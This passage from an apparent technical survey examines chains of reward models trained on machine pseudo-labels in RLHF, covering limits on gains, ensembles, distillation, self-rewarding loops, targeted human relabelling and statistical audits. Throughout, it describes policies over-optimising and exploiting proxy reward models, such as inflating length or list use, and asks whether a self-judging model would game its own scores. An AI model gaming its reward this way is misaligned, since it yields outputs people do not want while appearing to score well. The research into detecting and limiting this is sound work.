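where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If K is the smaller term, the policy has not moved far enough to use all the information in the comparisons. If the logarithm is smaller, moving further can't raise the limit and risks over-optimisation. The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

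With p = 1 and 1,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 7.6 and the gain is at most 3.9σ. With a million comparisons, the logarithm is 14.5 and the gain is at most 5.4σ, so a thousand times as much data raises the limit by only 38%.

To test the theory, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on different amounts of this data and measured the peak gold score for each. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The peaks clearly grow very slowly with more data, but for this proxy the results barely distinguish √(log M) from log M. For the two larger proxies, √(log M) fitted significantly better.

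The researchers also tested noisy labels drawn at random from the Bradley-Terry model, which reversed 33.6% of the labels, mostly for pairs with similar gold scores. The square-root formula still explained about 95% to 96% of the variation, although log M fitted very slightly better for the smallest proxy. This suggests that the pattern holds under random disagreement, but it provides little evidence about systematic mistakes. The researchers selected or reweighted stored answers without training a policy, and they used no human labels.

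Aouad and colleagues' limit also applies to chains, though they don't discuss this, because it holds for any policy that uses the comparisons, whatever steps lie between the comparisons and the policy. If a chain starts with 1,000 comparisons and produces a million pseudo-labels from them, the limit is still 3.9σ. Developers who counted the pseudo-labels as real comparisons would set a KL budget of 14.5 when the data supports only 7.6.

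That limit is probably too strict for real chains, because the theory assumes that one answer's score gives no information about another's. This leaves out the pretraining knowledge that a chain is meant to use. The limit is still a reason not to let a policy move further just because a chain has produced more labels.

### Does a chain make over-optimisation worse?

The case that it does has four premises:

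1. Every reward model overrates some outputs.
2. A model that learns from another reward model's labels inherits some of its errors.
3. Optimisation moves the policy towards the outputs that the last model overrates.
4. No human label for those outputs corrects the error.

The conclusion is that a policy trained on the last reward model will over-optimise sooner, or more severely, than one trained on the first.

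Reward models almost certainly overrate some outputs. Gao and colleagues found over-optimisation with proxy reward models of very different sizes, and being part of a chain is no reason to expect a model to be exempt.

There is also evidence that errors pass between models. In OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments, students agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right. In the self-training experiment with Gemma, the model's weakness on the Chat Hard category lasted through all three rounds. The Gemma result covers several links, but only for ordinary benchmark answers, not the unusual ones that a policy may produce after long training. Students also do not inherit every error, because they can average out irregular mistakes.

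Gao and colleagues measured the effect of optimisation after one link. The closest evidence for a longer chain comes from the small Gemma policy, which did better with labels from the self-trained reward model than with labels from the first one. But its single round of DPO may have ended well before quality peaked, and the researchers did not track quality as the policy moved further from its starting point.

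By definition, a pure chain uses no human labels beyond the seed set, but neither does a reward model trained only on the seed labels. The argument therefore holds only if the last model's errors are easier to exploit than the first model's. They may be, if each link strengthens a preference for long answers. But if the last model is larger than the first, it could be harder to exploit, as larger proxy reward models were in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

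So the inheritance of errors is the only part of the argument that researchers have measured directly over more than one link, and they have done so only on benchmarks. To test the whole argument, they could train one policy on the first reward model of a chain and another on the last, then have people judge both at increasing KL divergences.

### Ensembles and shared errors

One proposed defence is to score each answer with several reward models and lower the reward when they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They compared three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

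| Answer | Scores from five models | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.7, 0.6, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.6 | 0.68 |
| Overrated by one model | 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 3.0 | 0.76 | 0.1 | 0.13 |

The mean favours the overrated answer, while the two more cautious rules favour the good one.

In best-of-n sampling, Coste and colleagues saw no over-optimisation with either cautious rule. With correct labels, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average for a single reward model. When the researchers reversed 25% of the labels, the improvement was 70% to 75%, but averaging the ensemble's scores no longer prevented over-optimisation. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small KL penalty to prevent it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which lowered performance.

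These results depend on the models making different mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this with preference data labelled by people. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds and trained five reward models from each. Reward models that shared a pretraining run tended to overrate the same outputs. In one best-of-n test with summaries, the chosen summary beat the original policy's 85.3% of the time with a single reward model. This rose to 87.3% with an ensemble from one pretraining run and 90% with an ensemble from five. A larger reward model trained on the same human preferences judged the summaries, so it may have shared some of their errors.

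Reward models that were pretrained separately still shared some errors. About 8% of the answers in one human preference dataset contained lists, but after reinforcement learning with the ensemble, roughly half of the policy's answers did. In another task, summaries became twice as long, and in a third, training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter and less specific. All the models in each ensemble rewarded these changes, so there was no disagreement to penalise. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the models extrapolate in the same way to outputs far from their training data.

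In self-training, every reward model starts from the same pretrained model and learns from its predecessor's labels, so ensembles are likely to protect a chain less well than they protected the policies of Coste and colleagues. Ensemble members with different pretraining would still learn the same systematic mistakes if they all trained on the same pseudo-labels.

Newer designs mainly reduce the compute that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes several, including multiple output layers on one shared model, LoRA ensembles, and a single reward model made by averaging the parameters of several. Eisenstein and colleagues note that the work after theirs on LoRA ensembles and parameter averaging varied only the fine-tuning, so it did not address errors from a shared pretraining run.

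### Distilling the reward model

Another defence aims to stop the policy from treating every label as certain. DPO raises the policy's implicit reward for the preferred response relative to the other. The implicit reward is

implicit reward = β · log(policy's probability / starting policy's probability)

where β is a positive constant. When each pair has only one label, the gap between the two implicit rewards can in theory grow without limit. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, show that the policy can satisfy DPO by making the rejected responses almost impossible. It may then give most of its probability to responses that appear nowhere in the data, and almost none to the preferred ones.

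Their alternative is to train an explicit reward model first and make the policy match its scores:

loss = (difference in reward scores − difference in implicit rewards)²

If the reward model scores one response 1.2 points above another, the policy is trained until their implicit rewards also differ by 1.2, and training doesn't widen the difference further. The pairs need no human labels of their own, so this step is also a link in a chain. Like a soft pseudo-label, the score difference preserves the reward model's uncertainty.

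Distillation can't correct a wrong score, so Fisch and colleagues also propose a cautious version that uses a family of reward models. It maximises the policy's improvement according to whichever model rates that improvement lowest. Both versions did about as well as DPO on unbiased preference data and significantly better on biased data. The cautious version needs at least one model in the family to be a reasonable guide to human preferences, and there may not be one if every model derives from the same biased seed labels.

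### When the policy judges its own answers

A chain becomes a closed loop when the policy both writes and judges the next round's answers. Yuan, Pang and colleagues built such a loop in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), using the 70-billion-parameter language model Llama 2. They first trained it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 example judgements of answers. A version of the model had written these judgements, and the researchers kept only those that agreed with human rankings.

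In each round, the model wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored them from 0 to 5. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a preference pair, and the model trained on these pairs with DPO. The first round used about 4,000 pairs and the second about 7,000.

The table shows how the model changed. The win rate is against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as the judge. ARC-Challenge is a test of science questions with known answers.

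| Stage | Agreement with human rankings | Win rate | Answer length, relative to the first row | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human seed data only | 78.7% | 9.9% | 1.0 | 57.5% |
| One round of self-rewarding | 80.4% | 15.4% | 1.4 | 54.5% |
| Two rounds | 81.7% | 20.4% | 2.3 | 53.1% |

The model became a slightly better judge without new human labels, as it should in a successful chain. But most of its improvement came from the examples based on human rankings, which had already raised its agreement with people from 65.1% to 78.7%. Two rounds of the loop added only 3 points. People also wrote the ranked answers in this test, so the test may not reveal errors in judging the model's own answers, which are much longer.

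The win rate doubled, but longer answers could account for part of the increase. Yuan and colleagues compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written them, and also found growing improvement. But people can favour longer answers too, so this doesn't rule out the same bias. Claude 2, a language model from outside the loop, also compared versions of the policy to help decide when to stop training.

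Choosing the best of four answers is mild optimisation, with a KL divergence of only about 0.64, so two rounds of it provide little evidence about a long-running loop. Yuan and colleagues expect the gains to level off in practice and leave open whether the policy would learn to exploit its own judgements.

They found smaller gains in mathematics and reasoning, and suggested that the loop mainly helps the model use knowledge it already has. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also reports that existing self-rewarding methods perform poorly in mathematics, and proposes that the model judge each step of a solution instead of the whole answer.

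A simplified loop in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) helps show why gains might level off. The model's reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability it already gives that answer. Each round trains the next model to widen the gap in log probability between two answers by their difference in reward. If training succeeds exactly, this squares the ratio of their probabilities. If there are only two possible answers and the model gives one a probability of 60%, that probability rises to 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three. This happens whether that answer is right or wrong, and after a few rounds the probability has little room left to rise.

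*CREAM* (2024) compares an ordinary self-rewarding loop with one that adds a consistency term to discourage unstable judgements. The table shows the accuracy of a Llama-3 model on five tests with known answers.

| Test | Before the loop | Ordinary, one round | Ordinary, two rounds | CREAM, one round | CREAM, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 86.8 | 87.8 | 87.2 | 88.9 | 89.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 80.1 | 80.4 | 81.2 | 80.9 | 83.4 |
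| OpenBookQA | 86.4 | 87.8 | 87.3 | 88.0 | 90.2 |
| SIQA | 69.5 | 71.0 | 70.4 | 69.8 | 72.1 |
| GSM8K | 78.4 | 78.0 | 77.5 | 81.0 | 81.7 |

The ordinary loop's scores fell on four of the five tests in its second round, while CREAM's rose on all five. The drops were at most 0.6 points, and the ordinary loop's model still scored higher than at the start on every test except GSM8K, which looks more like a stall than a collapse. A consistency term can reduce the effect of judgements that change from one check to the next, but it can't identify a mistake that the model makes every time.

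How the model judged its own answers also mattered. When it judged them in response to a written prompt, as in Yuan and colleagues' loop, its accuracy fell below its starting level on four of the five tests after one round. *CREAM* also reports that Fisch and colleagues' distillation method got worse in the second round of a loop. That version used the same prompted judgements, which may have caused the decline rather than distillation itself.

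## Adding fresh human labels along the chain

Training moves a policy away from the outputs that people have judged, so an obvious fix is to have people judge the new ones. This requires some of the human effort that a chain is meant to save. The amount depends on the number of new labels and on which outputs people judge.

### Four rounds of new labels

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied a schedule with four rounds. In each round, the current policy generated two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters chose the better one in place of a human labeller. They then trained a new proxy reward model on the choices and used it to train the policy. The proxies had 70 million or 160 million parameters and the policy had 410 million, all very small by current standards.

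In the first round, the policy's gold score collapsed once its KL divergence passed about 200 and eventually fell below zero. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at high divergence, as long as each round restarted from the original policy. The proxy and gold scores also moved closer together from round to round. The gains levelled off after three rounds, and every version of the method still showed some over-optimisation after the fourth.

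The researchers compared several ways to carry results from one round to the next.

| What carries over | Options | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | The newest only, a sample of the same size from all rounds, or all of them | Using all the labels worked best |
| Reward models | The newest only, the average or lowest score from all of them, or one model with averaged parameters | The options differed little with the smaller proxies. With the larger ones, the average and lowest scores came close to the result of pooling all the labels |
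| Policy | The original policy, the latest policy, or a mixture of the two | Restarting from the original policy was the most reliable |

In the version that used only the newest labels, the fourth reward model trained on 1,000 labels, the same number as the first, but withstood optimisation much better. The labels were therefore more useful when they covered outputs from a later policy. Pooling all 4,000 labels did better still, but measuring how much of that advantage came from having more labels would require a run with 4,000 labels from the original policy.

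The first round was also a weak baseline, because its proxy was trained on only 1,000 comparisons. Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than guessing. Some of the improvement in later rounds may therefore come from passing that threshold, in which case a chain with a large seed set would gain less from each new batch.

A policy that had already over-optimised did not recover when new labels were added. When each round continued from the latest policy, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. When the policy was restarted each round, with the same labelling schedule, the score kept improving. Long training had made the policy's outputs less varied, so a better reward model had few different outputs to score. Mixing the latest policy with an earlier one produced steady gains on average, but it also failed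 in the runs with the worst over-optimisation.

Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, which revealed a part of the remaining problem that average scores had hidden. In every round, the two distributions became more similar at first, then diverged again as the policy's outputs moved beyond those in the training data.

### Written feedback from an expert

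A preference label records only which response is better, while a written critique also explains why, so a reward model might need fewer critiques than labels. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tested this idea on work that experts can judge well but only in small amounts.

The experiments used two settings. In one, the language model Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, and Claude Opus 4.1 acted as the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned a first experiment for each of several hundred AI alignment research proposals, and Claude Opus 4.5 acted as the expert. The expert wrote a critique of each story or plan, then scored the story or plan from 0 to 100. In each setting, the proxy reward model started from the same model that wrote the stories or plans.

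The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Train the policy on the proxy's scores.
2. Check a sample of its work with the expert, and stop when the expert's score falls.
3. Collect written feedback on the policy's current outputs.
4. Update the proxy with this feedback and resume training.

To find the ceiling on improvement, the researchers trained each policy directly on the expert's scores. This raised the expert's rating by 39 points for the stories and 18 for the plans. Training on the uncorrected proxy achieved only 8% of that gain for the stories and 39% for the plans, even though the researchers used the expert to choose the stopping point.

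They then tried two ways to update the proxy. The first gave it a rubric that a strong model wrote after reading ten examples of the expert's grading. The second fine-tuned it until it could reproduce the expert's critiques and scores. The fine-tuned proxies withstood optimisation for longer, so the researchers updated them at fixed intervals instead of waiting for the expert's score to fall.

| Proxy reward model | Gap recovered, stories | Saving in expert samples | Gap recovered, plans | Saving in expert samples |
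|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric | Up to 35% | 50 times fewer | About 35% | 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on written feedback | About 80% | Up to 20 times fewer | 100% | 10 times fewer |

With more expert samples (20,000 at the start and 10,000 more in each round), fine-tuning recovered the whole gap for the stories too, but the saving shrank to a factor of 3. The run that used the fewest samples started with 3,000 and added 1,500 in each round. Much smaller amounts did not work, because fine-tuning on a few samples at first made the proxy agree less with the expert.

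For the plans, a rubric did no better than leaving the proxy unchanged. The rubric runs also used most of their expert samples for monitoring. Each check for over-optimisation took 100 samples, and choosing among candidate rubrics took 800 or more, so a developer who collected only enough labels for training would run out.

Score-only feedback held up much worse. A proxy trained on scores alone, with as much data as the largest run, was over-optimised within 200 training steps of every update. A proxy trained on critiques alone did as well as one trained on the same amount of data with both critiques and scores. The critiques therefore seem to matter more than the scores. However, the score-only proxy produced its scores directly, while the others wrote out an assessment first, so that extra reasoning may explain part of the difference.

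Ye and Benton also found evidence that feedback has to be updated as the policy changes. They restarted the story-writing policy and trained it on proxies from different rounds. All the proxies agreed with the expert about equally well on the original policy's stories, but after several hundred training steps, the later proxies agreed with the expert more than the earlier ones did. Proxies from the second and third rounds fully recovered the gap, but the first, which had learned only from the original policy's stories, did not. As in the experiments with four rounds of labels, the later proxies had also been trained on more data.

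The savings of 10 and 20 times are relative to having an expert score every output during training, which ordinary reward models already avoid, so they are not label multipliers. The expert was a language model, whose standards may be easier to learn than a person's. Haiku and its expert come from the same company, so they may have some of the same preferences, which could help explain why the uncorrected proxy did so much better on the plans. The researchers ran each method only once or twice.

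### Looking for the labels most likely to be wrong

People can also correct a language model's labels directly. If the model labels 75% of pairs correctly, a person who checks random pairs will find one mistake in every four pairs. Checking pairs that the model gets wrong half the time would correct twice as many mistakes for the same effort.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, look for these pairs with a reward model. They first label every pair with GPT-4o and train the reward model on those labels. They then calculate a margin for each pair, which is the reward model's score for the response GPT-4o preferred minus its score for the other. A large positive margin means that the label fits the general pattern in the data. If the margin is negative, the reward model gives the other response a higher score despite having been trained on the label, so the label is more likely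 to be a mistake.

Suppose four pairs have margins of 2.8, 0.3, −0.6 and −2.5. The method might keep the first label, leave the second pair out of the next round, send the third to a person, and reverse the fourth label without human review. The exact cutoffs depend on where the margins start to change sharply. The next reward model trains on the kept labels and the human labels, with each human label repeated four times so that the far more numerous machine labels don't outweigh them. The researchers repeat these steps several times on a random quarter of the data. The final reward model then labels the whole dataset, which is a link in the sense used here.

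On HH-RLHF, a reward model trained on GPT-4o's labels was 74.7% accurate. Human labels for 6% of the dataset, about 9,700 pairs, raised accuracy to 89.6%. On a set of summary comparisons, human labels for 7% of the data, about 6,500 pairs, raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. Each human label improved accuracy 15.9 times as much as a randomly placed one on the first dataset and 5.3 times as much on the second.

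Another experiment started with labels from the weaker GPT-4o mini and left out parts of the method. The table shows the reward model's accuracy.

| Version | HH-RLHF | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| Five rounds without human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Five rounds with human labels, but without repeating them or leaving out doubtful pairs | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| Five rounds of the full method | 87.7% | 83.7% |

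The loop achieved almost nothing without human labels. Adding them made almost no difference when they carried the same weight as the machine labels and the doubtful machine labels stayed in the data. A small number of corrections can change what a reward model learns only if the training gives them enough influence.

Xu and colleagues report that their method matches full human annotation with 6% to 7% of the effort. Policies trained on its labels did slightly better than policies trained on the full set of human labels. On HH-RLHF, Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred their answers to those of the policy before preference training in 58.1% of comparisons, against 55.7% for policies trained on full human annotation and 49.2% for policies trained on GPT-4o's labels.

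A serious problem with these figures is that some of the "human" labels were not the ones people originally gave. The researchers first trained a reward model on the original labels, then reversed those that contradicted its predictions, which were 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in the summary data. They used the resulting labels as the correct answers in all their experiments. The reversals made the labels more consistent, but also easier for another reward model to predict. Some of the reversed labels were probably matters of taste, since Yeh and colleagues' closer inspection of HH-RLHF suggested that clear mistakes are much rarer than 25%.

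The experiments also used existing labels instead of collecting new ones. In practice, the method would give people the most difficult pairs to label, and their judgements are likely to be least consistent on those pairs. The figure of 6% to 7% is therefore probably optimistic.

Ye and Benton found no benefit from choosing samples on which the proxy was uncertain or disagreed with the expert. The two results are compatible because the chosen samples served different purposes. A rubric needs a handful of examples that show what the expert values, and random ones may do this just as well. Correcting a dataset requires finding individual mistakes, so it matters a great deal which samples people check.

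### Human labels as a guide for machine labels

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the largest published effort of this kind, used human labels mainly to guide and check machine labels. The team collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and kept 26 million. The pairs already had labels of uneven quality, mostly from language models. The 3-billion-parameter model that Fan and colleagues used for comparison in their work on web text is one of the resulting reward models.

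The first stage covered about a million pairs in eight rounds. People labelled some of them to create a trusted set, and language models labelled others. In each round, the researchers trained a reward model on the machine labels and tested it on the trusted set. For every trusted pair it got wrong, they retrieved eight similar pairs from the unchecked data. For every pair it got right, they retrieved 8 × (1 − p) pairs, rounded up, where p was the probability it gave the correct answer. A probability of 0.7 therefore brought in three pairs, and 0.95 brought in one. Language models then labelled the new pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples.

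The second stage used no human labelling and covered the remaining pairs, about 97% of the total. A pair could keep its existing label if the best reward model from the first stage agreed with that label. Otherwise, language models judged the pair again. Another reward model, trained only on the human-verified pairs, provided a further check.

The best model trained on the 26 million pairs has 8 billion parameters and averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model in the comparison, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. Curation was essential to this result, since adding 12 million uncurated pairs in an early version of the project did not improve the starting model.

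Liu and colleagues repeated the first round with different kinds of curation to see which part of the process mattered. Curation by language models without human examples raised the reward model's score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Human curation raised it 2.3 points above its starting score. When the language models' prompts included similar human-labelled examples, the score was 0.9 points higher than with language models alone, so some of the benefit of human labelling extended to pairs that no person had judged.

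The value of a human label depended heavily on the labelling procedure. A separate test compared three procedures, starting from a reward model that scored 71.0 on average.

| What the annotators had | Resulting score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 |
| The same, plus a description of what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| The full procedure, with detailed rules, search engines and language models as assistants | 74.2 |

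The full procedure gained 3.2 points and the simplest one gained 0.4, so counting human labels without regard to their quality can be misleading. The procedure resembles recursive reward modelling in that the most valuable labels were not purely human, although the rules forbade annotators to leave the decision to a language model.

Liu and colleagues say that fully automatic curation did not give satisfactory results, but they could not afford to use the newest reasoning models at scale. The finding may not hold for stronger models released since. Their ablations compare kinds of curation rather than numbers of human labels, so they don't provide a label multiplier either.

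### More machine labels than human ones

*CHEEMS* (2025) compares quantity and quality more directly, using Chinese-language reward models. People labelled about 37,600 comparisons between answers to Chinese prompts, and GPT-4o labelled about 332,000. Wen, Lou and colleagues trained a 72-billion-parameter reward model on each set.

They also trained a third model on filtered GPT-4o labels. GPT-4o's labels were sometimes inconsistent, for example preferring answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. They used a reward model trained on the human labels to choose which of GPT-4o's labels to keep. This is also a link in the chain, but here the first reward model selects labels instead of creating them.

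The table shows the results on a human-labelled Chinese benchmark and the English-language RewardBench. The Chinese score is the average of the share of pairs that a model ranks correctly and the much lower share of prompts for which it ranks every pair correctly.

| Training labels | Chinese benchmark | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 64.7 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4o | 54.9 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4o, filtered by a reward model trained on human labels | 63.2 | 90.9 |
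| Human and filtered GPT-4o labels together | 65.7 | 91.9 |

Training on nearly nine times as many labels from GPT-4o produced a score almost 10 points lower on the Chinese benchmark than training on the human labels. Filtering recovered 8.3 of those points, so most of the shortfall came from labels that a reward model trained on human judgements could identify. The combined set, which also had a correction for answer length, beat the human labels by only one point in Chinese. The gain in English was 2.2 points, perhaps because the human set was too small to prepare the model for unfamiliar kinds of data.

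Wen and colleagues conclude that AI-generated data, even in large amounts, does not fully capture human preferences. Their test favours the human labels to some extent, because the benchmark and the human training data came from the same labelling procedure. GPT-4o is also an old model now. Still, the comparison agrees with *Skywork-Reward-V2* on an important point. Using a small set of human labels to decide which machine labels to trust helped more than using a large set of machine labels alone.

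### Auditing a chain with a small sample

Developers also need a separate, random sample of human labels to measure how well a chain works. They can't use the labels used to train or correct it. Labels chosen for checking because they looked wrong are especially unsuitable, since they would make the chain seem much worse than it is.

The simplest audit ignores the machine labels and calculates everything from the human sample. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses both. It takes the average machine verdict on a large dataset and corrects it by the average error that people find on a small one:

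estimate = average machine verdict on the large set + average of (human verdict − machine verdict) on the small set

Suppose developers want to know how often people prefer a new policy's answers to the old policy's. The last reward model in a chain compares 20,000 pairs of answers and rates the new policy's answer higher in 70% of them. People and the reward model then both compare another 500 random pairs, with the following results.

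| | Reward model prefers new policy | Reward model prefers old policy |
|---|---|---|
| People prefer new policy | 285 | 15 |
| People prefer old policy | 60 | 140 |

People prefer the new policy in 300 of the 500 pairs, or 60%. The reward model ranks it higher in 345, or 69%, so it overstates the win rate by 9 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 70% − 9% = 61%.

The 500 human verdicts alone would give an estimate of 60%, with a 95% margin of error of 4.3 points. The combined estimate has a margin of 3.4 points, which would take about 815 human verdicts to match without the machine verdicts. Giving the machine verdicts a weight of about 0.7 instead of 1 would make the combined estimate as precise as one from about 930 human verdicts.

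The gain arises because the reward model agrees with people on 85% of the pairs. Its errors therefore vary less than the human verdicts, and a small sample is enough to estimate the average error. If the reward model guessed at random, the unweighted method would be less precise than the human sample alone. A well-chosen weight would then be close to zero, and the machine verdicts would have almost no effect.

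The method suits chains because its results remain valid even when the reward model makes systematic mistakes. If the reward model favours long answers, the human sample shows how much this distorts the average, even if nobody knows the cause. But the human-labelled and unlabelled sets have to come from the same kind of data. Once further training has changed the policy, the old correction may no longer apply, and people have to judge a new sample.

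The method also corrects only averages, so it can miss rare mistakes. If a reward model overrates one answer in 1,000, as in the earlier example, a sample of 500 random pairs has about a 37% chance of including none of the overrated answers. Developers have a much better chance of finding the mistake if people judge the answers a policy produces after training on the reward model, because optimisation favours overrated answers.

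### How much a machine judge can save

A better judge would further reduce the number of human labels in an audit, but one is often not available. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, it can at best halve the number of human labels needed. This limit holds for every method of correcting the judge's bias, including prediction-powered inference, even with unlimited machine verdicts.

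To see where the limit comes from, suppose developers measure the accuracy of reward model 2 by using reward model 1 as the judge, and each is right about 800 of every 1,000 pairs. The judge is most informative if the two never make the same mistake. In that case they disagree on 400 pairs, and each is wrong on 200 of them. When they disagree, then, either model is equally likely to be wrong, and only human labels can show which one is.

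With unlimited machine verdicts, the saving depends on the correlation r between two facts about each pair, namely whether reward model 2 agrees with the judge and whether it agrees with people:

value of each human label = 1 / (1 − r²)

In this example r² is 0.375, so each human label is worth 1.6 labels. If both models were 90% accurate, each label could be worth at most 1.8, and this limit approaches 2 as their accuracy approaches 100%. Each label is worth less if the models share some of their mistakes.

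| Mistakes that the two models share | Disagreements per 1,000 pairs | What 1,000 human labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 1,600 |
| As many as chance would produce | 320 | 1,360 |
| All | 0 | 1,000 |

The last row is the most worrying for a chain. If reward model 2 has learned all of reward model 1's mistakes, the two always agree, so using reward model 1 as the judge provides no information about reward model 2's accuracy. Real models will fall somewhere in between, but students tend to copy their teachers' mistakes, so an earlier model in the chain is a poor judge. A judge from outside the chain can save more than half of the labels if it is more accurate than the model under test, but for the most capable models, such a judge may not exist.

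The theorem limits how far machine labels can reduce the number of human labels needed to measure a model's accuracy with a given precision. It does not limit how much a model can learn from machine labels. A chain that needs only about a fifth of the usual human labels for training, as Llama did in the self-training experiment, may still need more than half the usual number for testing.
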